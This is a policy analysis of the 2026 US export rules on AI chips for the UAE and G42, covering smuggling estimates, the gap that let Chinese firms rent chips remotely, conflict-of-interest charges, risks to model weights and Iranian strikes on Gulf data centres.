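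The quantities so far are small. The 70,000 chips approved in November 2025 are about 1% of the Institute for Progress's estimate of American output in 2026. An allowance of 500,000 a year would be about 7%, enough to matter to American buyers if they are waiting for chips. But American companies would use part of that capacity themselves.

When BIS opened a route for selling some AI chips to China in January 2026, it required exporters to certify that the sales would not divert factory capacity from American customers (Federal Register, 2026). In the UAE rule, BIS states that licence-free access will not compromise the American build-out of data centres, but it doesn't require exporters to certify this.

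The promise of matching investment is also less firm than Lutnick first suggested. He told Coons that investment in both countries was "required", but about half an hour later he told Van Hollen that the agreement was "not a legally-binding commitment". Washington's real leverage was probably the licences. Just Security reports that Commerce approved chips in 2025 only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. BIS has now removed that approval step for G42.

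Administration officials also cite a much larger Emirati pledge, to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, mentioned it to Congress in February 2026, according to The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper. The UAE's ambassador said in March that the plan was on track despite the war. The plan covers energy and manufacturing as well as AI, so the total is a poor guide to how many American data centres the UAE will fund.

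The Gulf's other attraction was cheap energy and fast construction. Two Just Security contributors modelled data-centre economics and estimated that connecting a 100MW site in the UAE took around 22 months on average before the war, a surprisingly small advantage over the two years needed in the United States. When they added a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computer equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5% of the investment each year, building in the UAE probably earned less than building in America.

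Iran has also attacked the data centres. When the article appeared in July 2026, Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since early March, and Iranian missiles had just hit the company's Bahrain sites again. American companies that rely on capacity in the Gulf now have to plan for losing it.

### The Iran war as a reason

The war began on 28 February 2026, and Iran has since fired thousands of drones and missiles at the UAE. One reason the Bureau of Industry and Security gave for the July upgrade was Emirati support for the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury. The bureau also cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, which dates from September 2024.

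According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Emirati officials had asked the White House for the upgrade after the war began and pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a major defence partner in 2016.

Rewarding a partner that has taken heavy fire is a normal reason for a foreign-policy concession, and it may encourage other countries to help the United States. But this reason is separate from the market-share argument, and it doesn't explain why the reward should be chips with so few published conditions. BIS could have eased the UAE's access to military equipment, as it also did in July, while still requiring licences for AI chips.

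In March, Sacks called fears that Emirati chips would go to China "bogus" and argued that Iran wouldn't be bombing the UAE's data centres if they were serving China. The attacks are weak evidence about who rents computing power from G42, because Iran was hitting Gulf states to put pressure on Washington and Amazon's data centres were an obvious American target. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that the UAE had been a great partner on Iran but that this didn't prove it could keep a data centre secure.

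Senator Elizabeth Warren made a related objection in an August 2026 letter to Lutnick, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. She wrote that the UAE was the only country in Group A:5 that belonged to none of the international export-control regimes, whose members coordinate their restrictions on sensitive technology. She also cited press reports that the administration had overruled career staff who opposed the upgrade.

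### The Trump family's business with the UAE

Critics have offered another explanation for the concessions. World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family, issues a stablecoin called USD1, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. MGX used USD1 for its $2 billion investment in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. A stablecoin's issuer can earn interest on the dollars that back it. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn $80 million for each year the coins stayed in circulation.

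In a second transaction, an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, secretly agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Block's *President Trump says he was unaware of $500 million UAE investment*. Eric Trump signed the agreement four days before his father's inauguration in January 2025. Warren said the president's financial disclosure showed he had made $263 million from it.

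Warren called the July 2026 rule "corrupt" and asked for Lutnick and Kessler to testify about it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*. In her August letter, she asked Commerce for any security risk analysis it had done before changing the rule.

The White House denies the charge. Its spokeswoman Anna Kelly said Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and there were "no conflicts of interest", Fortune (2026) reported. A spokesperson for World Liberty called any connection between the investment and the chip decisions "100% false". Trump said he hadn't known about the investment and that his sons were handling the business. Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy and a co-founder of World Liberty, has divested from the company, according to a White House statement reported by KEYT, a California television station.

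Kelly's answer is incomplete because a trust run by the president's children keeps him out of daily decisions, but he still benefits if the company does well, and he knows that his family owns it. However, nobody has published direct evidence that the money changed the policy. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Good Morning America that Trump might have made the same decision without the money, but that "we've got no way to know that".

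None of this affects whether the strategic argument is correct. Huawei's output doesn't depend on who owns World Liberty, and a president with a financial interest can still choose a sensible policy. The charge matters more for choices the strategic argument doesn't settle. American market share would have grown just as much if Microsoft and Oracle had imported all the chips, so the goal of increasing it doesn't explain why BIS exempted G42 or promised to look favourably on MGX. An innocent explanation is that G42 and MGX are the UAE's leading AI companies and its government wanted them included. The best evidence for this would be an internal risk analysis from before July 2026, of the kind Warren requested.

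## Would the terms keep chips and computing power out of Chinese hands?

The market-share argument works only if the chips stay in the Gulf and serve the customers Washington had in mind. Lutnick expects this because of the "strong security guarantees" he announced in May 2025 and because American companies were to run the data centres. Sacks has argued that critics misunderstood the danger of diversion and that the deals carry extensive security requirements.

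Their case is strongest for a site that Microsoft or Oracle runs. An American operator is subject to American courts and needs a steady supply of chips for its data centres worldwide, so it would risk an enormous business by letting a few racks go to a smuggler. Much less of this applies to G42, which has been able to import chips for its own data centres without a licence since July 2026. Their case is also stronger for some routes to China than for others.

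### Smuggling

Smugglers already move a lot of AI chips into China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total AI computing power.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways, one based on chips diverted from legitimate supply chains and the other on chips reaching users in China. For the first, it collected twelve alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. For the second, it multiplied the number of black-market vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the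 number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for chips that bypass the vendors.

| Estimate, through 2025 | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From diversion cases | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The two methods roughly agree, but their inputs are uncertain. Nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a more recent article for the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 2 kilowatts a chip, that would be about 750,000 chips. Epoch AI's median a year earlier was 466,000.

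Two cases make up almost 90% of the volume in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged employees of Super Micro, a Californian server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. The indictment traces only $510 million of them to China, though prosecutors say most of the servers that the front company ordered for the defendants went there. They also allege that replicas standing in for the real servers deceived a Commerce Department inspector.

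The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

Epoch AI does not identify a Gulf data centre in any of its twelve cases. This supports the administration's argument a little, but the list stops at the end of 2025. Commerce approved the sales to G42 and Humain only on 19 November that year, so few of those chips could have arrived, let alone gone missing, by the end of December.

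Supporters of the deals can reply that a large, American-run site is easier to watch than a small reseller, because a 200MW data centre can't close down after one shipment as a reseller can. But Megaspeed also ran large data centres, and Super Micro is an American company. Megaspeed's size did make the gap easier to find, because Nvidia could compare import records with the machines on site, but the chips were already unaccounted for by then.

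Keeping chips in the Gulf therefore depends on somebody making that comparison regularly and checking that the machines are real. An inspector who only counted boxes would have passed the replicas. Fakes would be much harder to pass off if inspectors matched serial numbers and made each chip run a test computation. The Diffusion Rule required a count at each facility twice a year, and the unpublished licences of November 2025 may well require something similar. The July 2026 rule requires no counts from G42.

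In that rule, published in the Federal Register, BIS acknowledged that illicit procurement networks might try to exploit the UAE's new status and its excellent transport links. In response, it pointed to its export control officer in the country and its close work with the Emirati authorities. Both are useful, but the UAE is the region's main trading hub, and BIS has many other goods to watch there.

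The amounts at risk are modest so far. A GB300 equals about 2.5 H100s on Epoch AI's scale, which compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers. If a tenth of the 70,000 GB300s approved in November 2025 were smuggled to China, it would gain about 17,500 H100-equivalents, less than 3% of what smugglers had probably delivered already. If the UAE imported 500,000 GB300s a year, losing a tenth would give China about 125,000 H100-equivalents a year, more than the whole alleged shortfall at Megaspeed.

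Washington also allows some sales to China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a route for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, including Nvidia's H200, so smugglers would have less reason to take H200s from Abu Dhabi. The GB300, which G42 and Humain are allowed to buy, has a TPP almost three times that limit, so this route doesn't cover it.

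### Renting chips in the Gulf

A Chinese company that can rent chips doesn't need to smuggle them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy the hardware. Epoch AI's estimate doesn't include cloud access.

Giving Chinese users remote access to computing power was mostly legal until November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to 2009, when BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules. BIS repeated that advice in 2014.

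A Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai needed a licence to buy even one H100, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), but the export rules generally let it rent a thousand. Washington negotiated the Gulf deals while this gap was open. For the next eighteen months, the main protection against Chinese companies renting chips was whatever the private terms said about customers.

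Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. TPP is BIS's measure of chip performance, and the table shows how many chips the limit equals.

| Chip | TPP, roughly | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
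| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| A chip at the limit for sales to China | 21,000 | 570 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

The limit is low compared with the size of the Gulf projects. Two hundred GB300s are about 0.6% of what Commerce approved for G42 in November 2025. The limit is also low compared with what frontier training needs. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 760 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have started to control a model's weights. Chinese customers could still use that many chips to fine-tune a model, train a small one or run a finished one for many users.

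An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work between connected buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources and data over a network as a unified whole. A Chinese company might still rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators. That would work poorly for training one large model but well enough for running many copies of a finished one.

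The control appears to bind Humain as well as G42. Humain already needs a licence for its chips, so BIS could have restricted Humain's customers through licence conditions. The control matters more for G42, because it restores a licence requirement for shipments that would otherwise be exempt.

The restriction also applies after delivery. If G42 imported chips for OpenAI and later gave the capacity to a Chinese company, the change of use could itself require a licence. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". It is too early to tell whether any Gulf operator will have to turn customers away.

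Losing access to future chips is a serious threat to a company with G42's plans. Governments risk penalties too. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that Commerce would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or blacklisting.

Enforcement will be difficult, mainly because Chinese ownership is easy to hide. A Chinese developer could rent computing power through a third-country company whose real owner isn't named on any invoice. Johnson reports that the rule requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including indirect ownership. But the operator does much of this checking, and it loses a sale if it finds a Chinese owner. The UAE's ambassador has promised an outside auditor, which would help.

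Recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are also exempt. This spares ordinary businesses, but the chips that rank videos can also train language models, so somebody would have to watch what a Chinese social media company did with the chips it rented. BIS is responsible for enforcing all this, although it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

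Closing the rental route may also increase smuggling, because data centres that lose their Chinese tenants could sell off hardware that then reaches the black market. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reported that thousands of B300s had gone up for sale and that GPU Mart attributed a surge in sales to the new rule. A vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians.

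The November rule's list of five countries with a high risk of diversion omits the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but BIS already had licence requirements for both, so their omission does not show that the risk there is low.

A Singaporean cloud company now needs a licence for AI chips, while G42 doesn't unless an end-use or end-user control applies. Microsoft can buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but exporters have to file monthly reports on the sales. The July rule requires no such reports on Microsoft's chips in Abu Dhabi. Extending the monthly reports to the UAE would add little work, since exporters will have to prepare them for the other five countries anyway.

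### Theft of model weights

An American developer that serves customers from Abu Dhabi has to load its model onto the chips there. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy in less than 15 minutes.

The Diffusion Rule's six-month test for connections would have made this far harder. For a one-terabyte model, operators would have had to lock down any connection faster than about half a megabit a second, much slower than home broadband.

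The export control on weights is gone, so the remaining protections are the developer's own security, its contracts with its partners, and the criminal law on hacking and trade secrets. The private terms may add to these.

Developers have a strong reason to protect models that cost them a fortune to train, but they bear only the commercial loss from a theft. The damage to American security could be much larger, so a company may sensibly spend less on protection than Washington would like. This is also true of data centres in Texas, but in the Gulf a foreign government has legal power over the site, and American officials once distrusted G42, a builder there, for its links to China.

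American operators make the most difference here. If OpenAI or Microsoft controls the servers, the encryption keys and the staff who can log in, G42 can supply the building and the electricity without being able to read the model weights. Lutnick described roughly this arrangement in 2025, but it is optional under the July rule.

### Missiles and missing chips

The Diffusion Rule would not have protected Gulf data centres from the Iranian attacks of 2026, because its building standards were meant to prevent theft rather than withstand missiles.

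A strike makes chips harder to track, even though it doesn't give China any. Inspectors may be unable to visit for weeks, and operators may need to move undamaged servers in a hurry. Afterwards, it can be difficult to tell whether a missing processor was destroyed or taken away. The Diffusion Rule would at least have required operators to report such losses. BIS wrote the July rule after months of Iranian attacks, but did not ask approved buyers to account for chips lost in a strike.
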